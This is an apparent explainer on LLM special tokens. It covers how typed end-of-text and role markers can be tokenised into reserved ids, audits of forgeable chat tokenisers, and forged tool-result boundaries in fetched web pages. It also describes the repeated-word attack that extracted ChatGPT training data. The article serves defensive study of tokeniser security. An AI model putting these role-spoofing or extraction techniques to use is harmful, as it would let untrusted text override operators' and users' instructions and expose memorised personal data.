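# Special tokens in user text: how end-of-text and role markers halt or redirect language models

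## What special tokens are and how a model knows when to stop

Special tokens are reserved entries in a language model's vocabulary that mark structure, such as the end of a document, the start of a user's message or the point where a tool has to run. They appear in the same sequence as ordinary text, and the software around the model relies on them to identify who wrote each part of a conversation and when an answer is complete. Most also have a written form, such as ‹|endoftext|›, that anyone can type into a chat box, a web page or a file. If software converts that typed string into the real special token, a stranger's text can trigger a function that developers reserve for their own code. This can produce an odd answer, crash a program or make an attacker's instruction look like the user's own.

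Marker strings here use the look-alike brackets ‹ and › instead of the original angle brackets. Someone may well paste this text into a language model, and with the original brackets, a program could treat the examples as commands.

### Tokens, ids and the vocabulary

A language model receives text as a sequence of integers. Software called a tokeniser cuts the text into tokens and replaces each one with an integer, its token id. The vocabulary is the fixed list of all tokens that a model can receive or produce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives its usual size as 32,000 to 128,000 entries. Most vocabularies are built with byte-pair encoding. This algorithm starts from single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large body of text, and merges that pair into a new token. It repeats this until the vocabulary reaches the planned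 size. Common words end up as one token, while rarer words are split into several, so "unhappiness" might become "un" and "happiness".

Developers add special tokens to the vocabulary by hand, usually at the end of the list, rather than generating them through byte-pair encoding. Qwen's *Key Concepts*, a guide to Alibaba's family of models, lists 151,643 tokens from byte-pair encoding and 151,646 in the whole vocabulary. The difference of three matches the number of markers that Qwen lists for documents and turns.

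Each token id selects one row from a table of learned vectors, and the model computes only with those vectors. A special token therefore has its own vector. If its marker string is tokenized as ordinary text instead, the pieces select several other vectors, so the model receives a different input even though the two look the same on screen.

### What the reserved entries do

The oldest use of special tokens is to separate documents. Developers pack many documents into one long training sequence. In Qwen's training data, the end-of-text token ‹|endoftext|› follows each document to mark where it ends and an unrelated one begins.

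Chat models also need a way to mark who is speaking. Qwen's format opens every turn with ‹|im_start|›, follows it with the role as an ordinary word ("system", "user" or "assistant") and closes the turn with the end-of-turn token ‹|im_end|›. Meta's Llama 3.1 encloses the name of the role in a pair of header tokens, while Zephyr-7B has one marker for each role. These formats are not interchangeable. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B-Instruct are built on the same base model but use different markers, and *Chat templates*, part of the documentation for Hugging Face's Transformers library, warns that either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong ones.

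Tool-protocol tokens coordinate a model's exchanges with outside programs. In Llama 3.1, an end-of-message token signals to the surrounding program that the model has paused for a tool call and should resume afterwards. Qwen3 encloses its reasoning in a pair of thinking tokens and treats tool results as a special kind of user message, so a web page that a tool fetches reaches the model inside a turn marked with the user role. For images, one Qwen-style template on Hugging Face puts a reserved placeholder token between two vision markers, where the image data enters the sequence. The same template gives ‹|endoftext|› a second use as padding, which brings texts of different lengths to the same length.

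### One request from start to finish

The gpt-oss models are OpenAI language models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI's guide to harmony, their message format, shows a user asking one of them what 2 + 2 is and lists the token ids of the reply.

The application starts with a structured record: a role, "user", and a content, the question. A chat template then joins the record and the special tokens into one sequence, and the tokeniser supplies the ids. The table shows the prompt in its first four rows and the model's output in the rest. (A real prompt would open with a system message, which the example leaves out.)

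| Part of the sequence | Token ids | Who wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| start marker, "user", message marker | 200006, an ordinary id, 200008 | chat template |
| "What is 2 + 2?" | ordinary subwords | user |
| end marker | 200007 | chat template |
| start marker, "assistant" | 200006, 173781 | chat template |
| channel marker, "analysis", message marker | 200005, 35644, 200008 | model |
| a short passage of reasoning | 18 ordinary ids | model |
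| end marker, start marker, "assistant" | 200007, 200006, 173781 | model |
| channel marker, "final", message marker | 200005, 17196, 200008 | model |
| "2 + 2 = 4." | 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19, 13 | model |
| return marker | 200002 | model |

The fourth row is needed because a chat model still works by continuing a sequence. This row, called the generation prompt, opens an assistant message and so makes an answer the likely continuation. Hugging Face warns that without it, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

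The model generates text one token at a time. Given the sequence so far, it computes a score z_i for every token i in the vocabulary. The probability of token i is exp(z_i) divided by the sum of exp(z_j) over all tokens j. The software either draws the next token according to these probabilities or takes the most likely one, then appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. It chooses special tokens the same way it chooses words. Generation stops when the chosen token is an end token and the software responds by no longer running the model; the model has no separate mechanism for stopping.

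In a few lines of pseudocode, the whole path is this:

```
ids = tokenise(apply_chat_template(messages))
prompt_length = length(ids)
loop:
    probabilities = model(ids)
    next_id = sample(probabilities)
    append next_id to ids
    if next_id is in stop_ids: leave loop
    if length(ids) - prompt_length >= max_new_tokens: leave loop
    if length(ids) >= context_limit: leave loop
return text of ids[prompt_length:] without the special tokens
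```

In the example, the model generates 36 tokens. Seven are special tokens, and only the eight that spell "2 + 2 = 4." belong to the answer the user should see. The reasoning is in a separate "analysis" channel, which OpenAI advises developers to keep from users because the model was trained to lower safety standards there. The application therefore also needs the markers to determine which text to display.

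### The stopping rule

vLLM, a popular program for serving models, publishes the function behind the "leave loop" lines. After each step the function takes the id of the last generated token and compares it with the model's end token. If they differ, it compares the id with any further stop ids that the request names, and only then does it check the length limits. Operators can set a minimum length, below which the function skips all of these tests, or tell it to ignore the end token altogether.

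Hugging Face's Transformers library works in much the same way. Forgather's *EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria*, a guide from a small toolkit for preparing models, reproduces the relevant code, which checks whether the most recent id is in the set of end ids. It does no partial or fuzzy matching. Developers who want to stop on a phrase can add a stop string, and the library then searches the decoded output for it. This is a separate test that can fail in its own ways.

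None of these tests searches the prompt for an end token. Every earlier message in a Qwen conversation closes with ‹|im_end|›, which is also the token that stops generation, so a test that searched the prompt would end each conversation before the first word of the first answer. A marker in the input therefore does not by itself stop generation, even when the tokeniser has given it the reserved id. Like any token in the prompt, it can change the probabilities of everything that comes after it, and this may lead the model to generate an end token of its own and stop early.

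The prompt counts towards the length limit. vLLM ends generation when the prompt and output together reach the model's maximum length, and Hugging Face's *Transformers.js documentation* notes that the library's length limit includes the prompt. So a very long message can cut an answer short, whatever the message contains.

After an end token stops generation, the software normally hides it. Code from vLLM removes the token from the output text unless the developer asks to keep it, with a comment that this prevents "unintended exposure". Hiding the token is sensible for readers, but it makes faults harder to diagnose because an answer that ended too early looks the same on screen as one that ended as intended.

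All this depends on the model having learned to produce the end token at the right moment. Roitman writes that if it cannot do so during reinforcement learning, its responses grow without bound. He also advises developers to leave structural tokens such as role markers out of the loss that fine-tuning minimises. The token that closes an answer has to be included, however, because a model learns to stop only from examples in which it has to predict that token. OpenAI's guide accordingly recommends that training examples end with the return marker.

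### Two kinds of end token

The end-of-text token and the end-of-turn token are easy to confuse, partly because most software has only one setting for both, the "end of sequence" token. In the training data, a new document on another subject follows an end-of-text token, while the same conversation continues with another speaker after an end-of-turn token.

Chat models often have both an end-of-text token and an end-of-turn token because developers train them in two stages. Pre-training on a large body of text produces a base model that has been trained with only the end-of-text token. Training on conversations then adds the end-of-turn token, and the end-of-text token stays in the vocabulary. Meta documents that only the base models generate the end-of-text token in Llama 3.1, and its *Model Cards & Prompt formats* has the same note for Llama 4. Qwen is trained without an end-of-sequence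 token, but most serving frameworks need one to stop generation, so its developers set the end-of-turn token as the end-of-sequence token.

In practice, it is safer to give the software a list of stop tokens than a single one. According to Forgather, the chat version of Qwen 3 stops on either ‹|im_end|› (151645) or ‹|endoftext|› (151643), and the chat version of Llama 3 stops on any of three tokens: end of text, end of message and end of turn. If a developer adds a chat format to a base model but forgets to extend the list, the model ends its turn correctly and then keeps writing, because the software still stops only on the old token. This error is common because up to three files record the end token, and the library's generation function normally uses only one of them.

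Harmony further separates closing a message from stopping generation. The model can continue after an end marker, as in the seventh row of the table, where it finishes its reasoning and opens a second message by itself. Only the return marker and the tool-call marker stop generation. When the application stores the reply for the next round, it has to replace the return marker with the end marker so that past messages all have the same form.

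### Commands and data in one channel

*Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (Edelman, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes how system instructions, the user's question, a fetched web page and the model's own earlier replies all reach the model in a single stream of tokens. Only other tokens in that stream indicate who wrote what. OpenAI's guide ranks the roles for cases where instructions conflict, with system first, then developer, user, assistant and tool, so a marker and one ordinary word determine how much authority a passage has.

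In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, compared the problem of special tokens in user text to SQL injection, a much older security hole. Many websites send commands to a database in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written program builds these commands by pasting in whatever a visitor types. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can make the database execute it, and so read or change records they shouldn't have access to.

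Karpathy criticised the way tokenisers convert marker strings in any input into special tokens, which he said "leads to footguns at best and LLM security vulnerabilities at worst". (A footgun is a feature that easily leads programmers into harmful mistakes.) Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, repeated the comparison with SQL injection and explained the remedy it implies. In Microsoft's Phi-3-mini, for example, the marker for the assistant's turn has the id 32001. The template should insert that id, while the same characters in untrusted text should be split into six ordinary subwords. Willison added that many implementations fail to do this. Special tokens are kept out of message content only where the developer has set the tokeniser to make this separation, although Edelman and colleagues write that they can never appear there.

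David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous. Databases can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's input separately, so that the database can never interpret the input as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, he argued in December 2025 that a language model draws no such line internally: "there is only ever 'next token'". He was writing about prompt injection in general, meaning any untrusted text that a model follows as an instruction when it should treat it as data, and he doubts that a complete cure for it will ever exist.

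The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different steps. Karpathy was writing about the tokeniser, an ordinary program with fixed rules. A fix close to the database cure works there, which is to encode untrusted text so that it can never produce a reserved id. David C's objection concerns the model, which runs after the tokeniser. At that step, an instruction in plain English can do harm without a special token, and a forged turn may work even when its markers are encoded as ordinary subwords.

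## How tokenisers read a marker that a user has typed

In most chat software, the chat template joins the developer's markers and the user's words into one string before the tokeniser receives it, and nothing in that string records who wrote which part. If a user types ‹|im_end|›, those ten characters are identical to the ten that the template adds at the end of the message. The developer's tokeniser settings determine whether the typed characters become the reserved id or several ordinary subwords, and the main libraries have different defaults.

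### The table of added tokens comes first

*Nameless Tokenization* (Yang, Jang and Lim, 2026) describes how the compiled or "fast" tokenisers in Hugging Face's library handle markers. A table pairs the written form of every entry that a developer has added to the vocabulary by hand with its id. Before the subword model runs, the tokeniser searches the text for each string in the table. Wherever it finds one, it outputs the id and splits the text. The subword model then processes only the remaining text.

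```
encode(text):
    ids = []
    for piece in cut_at_added_strings(text):
        if piece is in added_table:
            append added_table[piece] to ids
        else:
            append subword_ids(piece) to ids
    return ids
```

The search ignores context, so it matches a marker in a code sample or in a forum post about markers just as it matches one from the template. Yang and colleagues tried marker strings alone, inside a sentence, repeated, and with spaces or line breaks around them.

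They also generated 16,415 variations of marker strings by changing capitals, inserting spaces and invisible characters, and substituting other Unicode forms. With default settings, 27.3% of these still put a reserved id into the sequence. A filter for the exact marker strings blocked all of those that did, which suggests that the tokeniser matches markers literally and splits a true misspelling into ordinary subwords.

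The subword model normally cannot produce a reserved id by itself, because byte-pair encoding only outputs entries from the base vocabulary and developers usually number the reserved ids above it. So if the software skips the table, the marker string isn't converted to its reserved id. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) confirmed this in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* for every model they ran, but they name one exception among the models they examined, Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2. It has five tool-protocol tokens whose ids lie inside the base vocabulary, so skipping the table isn't enough to rule them out.

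### One string, two encodings

Phi-3-mini's assistant marker has the reserved id 32001. In Willison's printout, the tokeniser reads the same characters as text and produces the ids 529, 29989, 465, 22137, 29989 and 29958 instead. The id 29989 appears twice because the marker contains two vertical bars.

GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, has only one special token, the end-of-text marker `<|endoftext|>`. When a user types this marker, the tokeniser converts it into either the single id 50256 or seven subwords: `<`, `|`, `end`, `of`, `text`, `|` and `>`.

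Both encodings decode to exactly the same characters. Zhan and colleagues point out that the request, the text the server handles and the audit log therefore show the same string in both cases. A developer has to record the token ids to know which encoding the model received. The person who typed the marker doesn't control the encoding, because the tokeniser runs on the server.

A tokeniser can read a typed marker as ordinary text. The example notebook for SentencePiece, Google's tokeniser library, encodes a short greeting enclosed in the start and end markers ‹s› and ‹/s›. By default, SentencePiece treats these markers as control symbols, which typed text cannot produce, so it splits them into brackets and letters, and the whole text becomes ten pieces. The notebook then trains a second tokeniser with the same two strings declared "user-defined". This tokeniser keeps each marker whole, and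 the text becomes six pieces.

The French company Mistral AI deliberately separates its markers from user text. Its *Control Tokens* describes a first version of the tokeniser in which the markers around an instruction were ordinary text of about three tokens each, so a user could type the same text and break the template. From the second version on, Mistral's code inserts the markers directly as ids and encodes each message separately, so no string a user types can produce one. Encoding everything as subwords, as the first version did, does not solve the problem, because a typed marker then matches the template's own exactly. The two differ only if the template uses reserved ids that user text cannot produce.

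That protection comes from Mistral's encoder, so a model run without it may not have the same protection. When Yang and colleagues ran Ministral-3-8B, one of the company's recent models, with standard tokenisation, typed copies of its turn markers reached the model as reserved ids.

Other libraries convert markers for convenience. An example in the documentation for Google's Gemma library passes a whole dialogue, including its turn markers, to the tokeniser as one string. The first id returned is the start-of-turn token. This saves the developer from assembling a list of ids by hand, but the same call also converts any markers that a user has typed.

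### tiktoken stops with an error

tiktoken is the tokeniser library that OpenAI publishes for its models. According to a copy of its source code at GeneNetwork, the standard `encode` function raises an error by default when the text contains the written form of a special token. Two parameters change this, and the table shows what they do to GPT-2's end-of-text marker.

| Call | Result |
|---|---|
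| `encode` with default settings | a ValueError and no ids |
| `encode` with `allowed_special` set to "all" or to a set that includes the marker | 50256 |
| `encode` with `disallowed_special=()` | 27, 91, 437, 1659, 5239, 91, 29 |
| `encode_ordinary` | 27, 91, 437, 1659, 5239, 91, 29 |

An empty `disallowed_special` only turns off the check, though its name may suggest that it permits everything. The code in GeneNetwork's copy first searches the text for disallowed markers and raises the error if it finds one. It then passes the text to the encoder with the list of allowed markers, and only markers on that list become special tokens. The list is empty by default, so without the check the encoder splits a typed marker into ordinary subwords. If a developer tries to get rid of the error by setting `allowed_special` to "all" instead, the user's text can produce reserved ids.

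The last row of the table, `encode_ordinary`, is a shortcut. The Docs.rs documentation for a Rust version of tiktoken describes it as equivalent to `encode` with an empty `disallowed_special`, but slightly faster.

An error ensures that no marker gets through unnoticed, and the developer has to decide what to do with it. But a single marker in a document can then halt any program that leaves the default in place, as LangChain's text splitter does. PyTorch's fine-tuning library, torchtune, avoids this by always passing an empty list for both parameters, so that any marker in the text is treated as regular text. It then adds the start and end tokens as ids, much as Mistral's design does.

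### Hugging Face converts the marker

Hugging Face's Transformers library has the opposite default and keeps the written form of a special token as a single token. The `split_special_tokens` option, described in *Utilities for Tokenizers*, the reference for version 5.8.1, makes the tokeniser split it instead, but is off unless the developer turns it on. In the reference's example, the start marker ‹s› remains one token by default and becomes three pieces, the two brackets and the letter, with the option on. The option has existed since August 2023, according to Willison, so the default has remained permissive for about three years.

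Two other settings have similar names but give no protection. `add_special_tokens` controls whether the tokeniser puts its own start or end tokens around a text. Turning it off does not stop the tokeniser from recognising typed markers. `skip_special_tokens` removes special tokens when the software turns ids back into text, so it may hide from the reader a marker that the model has already processed.

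According to the reference, passing `split_special_tokens` also affects the tokeniser's internal state. A program that uses one tokeniser for both the template and the user's text should therefore set the option on every call instead of assuming it has reverted to the default.

### The chat template does not protect message content

Most developers never tokenise messages themselves. They pass a list of messages to `apply_chat_template`, which returns the finished sequence. In 2024, Willison expected this function to handle typed markers correctly, but he asked for confirmation.

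Yang and colleagues have since tested it in an audit of 256 chat tokenisers. All but one (99.6%) produced a reserved id from a marker in message content when called through this function.

This happens because the tokeniser starts only after the template has joined markers and messages, and it searches the whole string for entries in its table. Hugging Face's guide to chat templates calls tokenising within the function "usually the safer option" because a developer who tokenises separately may add the start and end tokens twice. The guide doesn't mention markers in message content, and none of the function's documented parameters marks a message as untrusted.

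Turning on `split_special_tokens` for the whole prompt doesn't solve this. The function can pass extra settings to the tokeniser, but they apply to the finished string, so the tokeniser would also split the markers that the template wrote. The model would then lose the signals that separate one turn from the next. To make the option useful, a developer has to encode trusted and untrusted text separately and join the resulting ids. If the developer joins them as text instead, the tokeniser will find the user's markers again. Zhan and colleagues conclude that "the defence belongs at the tokenizer call rather than in the string".

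### Markers that the option misses

Even a developer who separates the text correctly can leave some markers exposed. By default, the tokeniser finds every entry in the table of added tokens in its first pass and gives each a single id. Turning on `split_special_tokens` makes it split only the entries that the model's developer has declared special, and it leaves the others whole without an error or a warning.

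Qwen3-8B is typical. Alibaba declared the turn marker ‹|im_start|› special, so the option splits it into six subwords. It did not declare the markers that open and close a tool call, a tool result or a block of reasoning special. Suppose an assistant based on this model fetches a web page that contains the marker for the end of a tool result. Even if the option is on and the developer has checked that it splits turn markers in the page, the end-of-result marker still reaches the model as its reserved id, so the tool result appears to close in the middle of the page.

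The defaults make such gaps likely. The library's `add_tokens` function adds a new entry to the table but does not declare it special unless the developer asks. The Hugging Face reference says that the declaration "mostly changes the normalization behavior", so a developer could easily miss that it also matters for security.

Developers have a practical reason not to declare tool markers as special tokens. An application has to find these markers in the model's output to know which tool to run and with what input, but software that turns ids back into text often removes special tokens. *Input sequences*, from the documentation of Hugging Face's lower-level tokeniser library, lists removal as the default, though the corresponding function in Transformers keeps them by default. In a forum thread, *Are special_tokens the only tokens guaranteed to be atomic?*, a developer wanted new tokens to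 stay whole but also to appear in the output, and asked whether a token could be unsplittable without belonging to the same class as the end and padding tokens. One post does not establish why Alibaba or any other company made its choice, but it shows that a single setting determines both which markers the software hides from readers and which it can split in untrusted text.

When a developer registers a list of extra special tokens during fine-tuning, the library by default replaces the existing list. According to the reference, the old entries stay in the vocabulary and still can't be split, but they lose their special status. Adding one marker could therefore mean that the option no longer applies to several others.

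Calling the byte-pair encoder directly bypasses the table, but Zhan and colleagues found that it also skips the steps that prepare text for the encoder. Leading spaces disappear, some accents are lost, and an emoji produces an empty list. A developer would probably miss these faults, because they would test marker strings, whose plain characters come through correctly. Working solutions empty the table but keep the preparation steps, as the nameless tokenisation of Yang and colleagues does for message content.

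### The audit of 256 tokenisers

Yang and colleagues took the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub. They excluded 120 that had no chat template and 24 whose tokenisers would not load without running code from the model's repository, which left 256. They formatted several test conversations with each model's template and noted which added tokens appeared in the output. Then they typed each token's text into a user message and checked whether the tokeniser converted it to the token's reserved id. They counted a tokeniser as forgeable if this happened for at least one token.

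All 256 were forgeable with default settings, and 56.6% still were with `split_special_tokens` on. The counts in the table are calculated from the percentages that Yang and colleagues published for each family.

| Family | Tokenisers tested | Still forgeable with the option on | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 59 | 50 | 84.7% |
| Nvidia | 11 | 9 | 81.8% |
| DeepSeek | 18 | 13 | 72.2% |
| IBM | 6 | 3 | 50.0% |
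| AllenAI | 4 | 1 | 25.0% |
| Microsoft | 10 | 2 | 20.0% |
| Meta | 8 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Google | 5 | 0 | 0.0% |
| OpenAI | 3 | 0 | 0.0% |
| Other | 132 | 67 | 50.8% |
| All | 256 | 145 | 56.6% |

Markers that are not declared special explain almost all of the remaining exposure. In 56.2% of the models, the template writes at least one such marker, and the number of models with a marker that can still be forged is only one higher. Markers for tool calls, tool results and reasoning remained forgeable most often.

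Several families contain too few models to compare companies reliably. IBM's 50%, for example, is three tokenisers out of six. The figures for Qwen and DeepSeek come from larger groups, and Qwen alone accounts for about a third of all the tokenisers that remain forgeable. The zeros for Meta, Google and OpenAI mean that the option covers every marker in their templates. But the option is off by default, and all of these models failed the test in that state.

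### The audit of 400 chat models

Zhan and colleagues also went through the most downloaded text-generation models on the Hugging Face Hub, but continued down the list until they had 400 with a chat template and a tokeniser that loads without custom code. Many of these models share a tokeniser, for instance because one is a fine-tuned version of another. After grouping models whose tokenisers behave identically, they had 67 distinct configurations.

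For every added token, they encoded its written form once with the option off and once with it on. If both runs gave the same single id, the option had not worked on that token. They then checked whether an attacker could exploit this. A marker counted only if its id appeared in the formatted prompt when a message contained its written form, and was absent otherwise.

In 33 of the 67 configurations, at least one tool-protocol token passes this test. This class of tokens includes the reasoning markers. The 33 configurations cover 255 of the 400 models (64%), and each leaves between 1 and 19 such tokens exposed, with a median of 4. Qwen3 has 6, GLM-4.5 has 10 and DeepSeek-V3.1 has 13. Llama-3.1, Llama-3.3 and the gpt-oss models have none, which agrees with the zeros for Meta and OpenAI in the first audit. Speaker markers are exposed much less often, in only 4 of the 400 models.

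### Why the two counts differ

Yang and colleagues began their audit with 400 models and kept 256, while Zhan and colleagues still had 400 after applying their conditions. The second sample therefore includes models further down the download ranking.

The two audits also counted different markers. Yang and colleagues tested only markers that a model's template writes, while Zhan and colleagues started from the whole table of added tokens and excluded any marker whose id was already in the prompt. So an opening reasoning marker that a template puts into every prompt could count only in the first audit, and a tool marker that is in the table but that the template never writes could count only in the second. Zhan and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, since an attacker who repeats a marker that the template already uses still adds a boundary where none should be.

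The choice of unit makes the largest visible difference. The second audit finds a gap in 49% of configurations but 64% of models, because an exposed configuration covers almost eight models on average and an unexposed one about four. The first audit's 56.6% is a share of models, so it is comparable to the 64%. Neither paper shows how much of the remaining seven-point difference comes from the sample and how much from the choice of markers. I would not read the difference as a trend, or as a disagreement about any particular model.

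Both audits examined downloadable files, and neither counted how many running services expose their users. A company can use its own encoder, or reject messages that contain markers before tokenising them. Zhan and colleagues tested six chat and tool markers on one common serving program, vLLM 0.11.0. All six reached the model as reserved ids, both from a user's message and from a tool result. The study excluded hosted services that accept only text, because their customers cannot choose which ids the model receives.

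## What an end-of-text token inside the prompt does to the model

If the tokeniser turns a typed ‹|endoftext|› into its reserved id, any effect on the answer comes from what the model learned about that token in training, not from a rule in the model's code. In training, the token normally came at the end of a document.

### How packing gives the token its meaning

Developers pack documents together because training is most efficient on sequences of one fixed length. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on sequences of 2,048 tokens, with only an end-of-text token between documents. They wrote that this token gives the model enough information to infer that the texts on either side are unrelated. *Graph Memory Transformer (GMT)* (2026) describes a research model trained with the same arrangement. Its training examples start at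 fixed points in one continuous stream, often mid-document, so only the token shows where one text ends and another begins.

Training rewards a model for giving a high probability to the token that actually comes next. Call the document before the boundary a, the end-of-text token E and the document after it b. If the developer draws documents at random, knowing a does not help to predict b:

P(b | a, E) = P(b | E)

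When a court ruling follows a recipe in a packed training sequence, a model that lets the recipe influence its predictions about the ruling will predict the ruling worse on average. Training therefore teaches the model to rely less on the text before an end-of-text token when predicting the text after it.

The equation holds only for unrelated documents. A reply in the Hugging Face forum thread *How does GPT decide to stop generating sentences without EOS token?* gives the example of a dataset of chapters from one book. Earlier chapters help predict later ones, so the model learns where chapters end but isn't trained to ignore what came before.

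Some developers deliberately pack related documents together. Zhao, Qu and colleagues (2024) did this with a search method in *Analysing The Impact of Sequence Composition on Language Model Pre-Training*, and it lowered average perplexity from 9.065 to 8.289 in models with a context of 8,192 tokens. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among, so lower is better.) Training this way does less to teach a model to discount the text before an end-of-text token.

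### Masks that block attention across documents

Models combine information from different positions through attention, using weights that add up to 1 for each position. With ordinary causal masking, a position can attend to itself and every earlier position, including those in unrelated documents in the same sequence. Intra-document masking limits attention to itself and earlier positions in the same document.

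*Regret Pre-training* (2026) gives a formula for such a mask. Let φ(i) be the number of the document that contains position i. The part of the formula that separates documents is:

M(i, j) = −∞ if φ(i) ≠ φ(j), and 0 otherwise

The software adds M(i, j) to the attention score between two positions before it converts the scores into weights with the exponential function. Because exp(−∞) is 0, a position in another document gets no weight. In the sequence A1 A2 E B1 B2, an unmasked model at B2 can use all five tokens, while a masked model can use only B1 and B2.

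Zhao and colleagues trained models of 1.3 billion parameters with and without this mask, on the same 150 billion tokens. With a context of 8,192 tokens and random packing, the mask lowered average perplexity from 9.065 to 8.079, and perplexity on GitHub code from 7.496 to 5.010. It also made training about 4% longer. If the unmasked models had learned to ignore everything before an end-of-text token, the mask should have made little difference, so I think they learned this only partly. The test may exaggerate the gap, because it presented each document alone, as the masked models had seen them in training.

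The benefit can be smaller. In *Fewer Truncations Improve Language Modeling* (2024), the mask lowered perplexity only from 9.64 to 9.53. Reading comprehension improved from 46.71% to 47.92%, but the summarisation score fell from 12.16 to 11.79.

In early 2024, Zhao and colleagues wrote that open-source training frameworks did not commonly use masks that block attention between documents. A year later, *Trillion 7B Technical Report* (2025) described these masks as typical, though its own model allows attention between documents in different languages. Models in use today may therefore have learned different things about the end-of-text token.

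When pre-training uses a document mask, the end-of-text token is usually the last position of its document, and no token in the next document can attend to it. The model learns when to produce the token but does not practise reading past it. Serving software treats a user's prompt as one text and applies no document mask, so tokens after a reserved end-of-text id can attend to it, which did not happen in pre-training. A model trained without the mask read past end-of-text tokens throughout pre-training, and this pushed it towards discounting the earlier text. I therefore expect unmasked models to discount earlier text more strongly and more regularly, but I infer this from the design of the masks, not from an experiment.

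Some models put the separator before each document instead of after it. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that developers typically need only one separator, which then serves as both start and end token. If it comes first, even a masked model has it in context for every document and can learn to treat it as a sign that a text begins.

### Discounting the earlier text

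Suppose a user asks a question, then pastes a log file that contains ‹|endoftext|›. If the tokeniser produces the reserved id, the boundary falls partway through the log. A model that fully applied the rule from pre-training would respond only to the text after the boundary. It might comment on the last lines of the log, or continue them, without answering the question. The developer's system prompt also comes before the boundary, so its instructions could lose influence too.

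An end-of-text token inside the prompt is likely to reduce the influence of the text before it, but not eliminate it. The earlier tokens remain in the sequence, and the model can still attend to them. Chat training also works against the effect because it rewards answers that take earlier turns into account. The chat template adds its own markers after the user's text, which indicate that the conversation is continuing.

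*The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026), a classification of attacks, lists forged end markers as a way to create a fake "new document" inside one prompt, but does not measure how often this works. Searches of the preprint literature found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that puts a reserved end-of-text id in the middle of a prompt and measures how the answers change, though one may exist elsewhere. This would be easy to test on a downloadable model by sending the same prompt twice, once with the marker encoded as the reserved id and once as ordinary subwords. Zhan and colleagues made this comparison for chat-turn markers.

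The closest test concerns the start token, which many models place before every prompt. It usually becomes an "attention sink", a position that receives a lot of attention although it carries little meaning. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model went to this token in a typical prompt. They argue that a sink is useful because a part of the model with nothing to add can direct its attention there, which keeps information from different tokens from blending too much.

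*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the start token with the token in position 16. The start token still acted as an attention sink in its new place. The first position also remained a sink, although it now held an ordinary token, and its sink-strength score in Llama 2 fell only from 0.932 to 0.918. A structural token in the middle of a text can therefore draw attention away from the words around it. But the experiment measured attention, not answers, so it does not show that the model disregarded the first 15 tokens.

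Barbero and colleagues also showed how much such effects depend on training. In small unmasked models that had seen the separator only between documents, putting it in front of a test text barely changed the loss (2.69 with it and 2.70 without). In other models, trained with a start token fixed in the first position of every sequence, removing that token raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, a severe failure. A token's name and place in the vocabulary don't show how strongly a particular model relies on it.

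### Stopping sooner

An end-of-text token in the prompt may also make the model more likely to produce an end token of its own. A small change in that token's probability at each step can greatly change the length of an answer.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model produces an end token with the same probability p at every step. Let L be the expected number of generated tokens, including the end token. The model always generates a first token. With probability 1 − p, that token does not end the answer, and the expected number of further tokens is again L. So L = 1 + (1 − p)L, which gives L = 1/p.

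| Stop probability | Expected length | Chance of more than 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 at every step | 500 tokens | 98.0% |
| 0.5 at every step | 2 tokens | 0.1% |
| 0.5 at the first step, then 0.002 | 251 tokens | 49.1% |

Raising the end token's probability from 0.002 to 0.5 cuts the answer from 500 tokens to 2, including the end token. For this to happen, the model's score for the end token has to rise by the natural logarithm of 499, or about 6.2, while the other scores stay the same. In the last row, half of the answers are empty and the other half have their normal length. This may be closer to what a user would notice, since the same message could fail once and work the next time.

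A model's stop probability is low in the middle of a sentence and high after a complete answer. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) found that networks trained to predict an end token track the length of their output, so the probability can also depend on how much the model has already written.

Packing explains this second effect less well than the first. In packed data, an end-of-text token comes before the opening of a new document and rarely before another end token, so the habit of stopping must come from somewhere else. One possible source is padding, since some models also use ‹|endoftext|› as their padding token. If a developer forgets to exclude the padding from the loss, the model learns that one end-of-text token follows another. The model may also stop early because it gives the question little weight and so has little left to answer.

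*Dependency-Guided Parallel Decoding in Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2026) says it is "trivially predictable" that the positions after an end token are end tokens too in diffusion language models, which fill in the positions of an answer in parallel instead of strictly from left to right. This is weak evidence for the same effect in an ordinary chat model, because the template places an end-of-turn token and the opening of the assistant's message between the user's text and the answer.

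### The repeated-word attack on ChatGPT

The best-known evidence for a reset comes from an attack in which the attackers typed no marker. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT (then gpt-3.5-turbo) to repeat a single word forever. It repeated the word several hundred times, then switched to unrelated text. Much of this text was nonsense, but a small fraction was copied word for word from the training data.

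For about $200, the researchers extracted more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. Of the 15,000 outputs they checked, 16.9% contained personal information that the model had memorised. They told OpenAI about the flaw on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing.

In an explanation they label speculation, Nasr and colleagues suspect that the repetition has an effect similar to the end-of-text token. They suggest that packing teaches a model to reset at this token and ignore all earlier tokens. A long repetition might trigger the same reset, and the model would then write as if starting a new document. They could not compare this with the real token because OpenAI didn't let users insert it through its API.

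In gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model whose token probabilities are visible, the measured chance of repeating a one-token word fell from 90% to below 0.1% after about 250 repetitions. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% after several thousand. The drop therefore depends on repeating a single token, which the reset hypothesis does not explain by itself.

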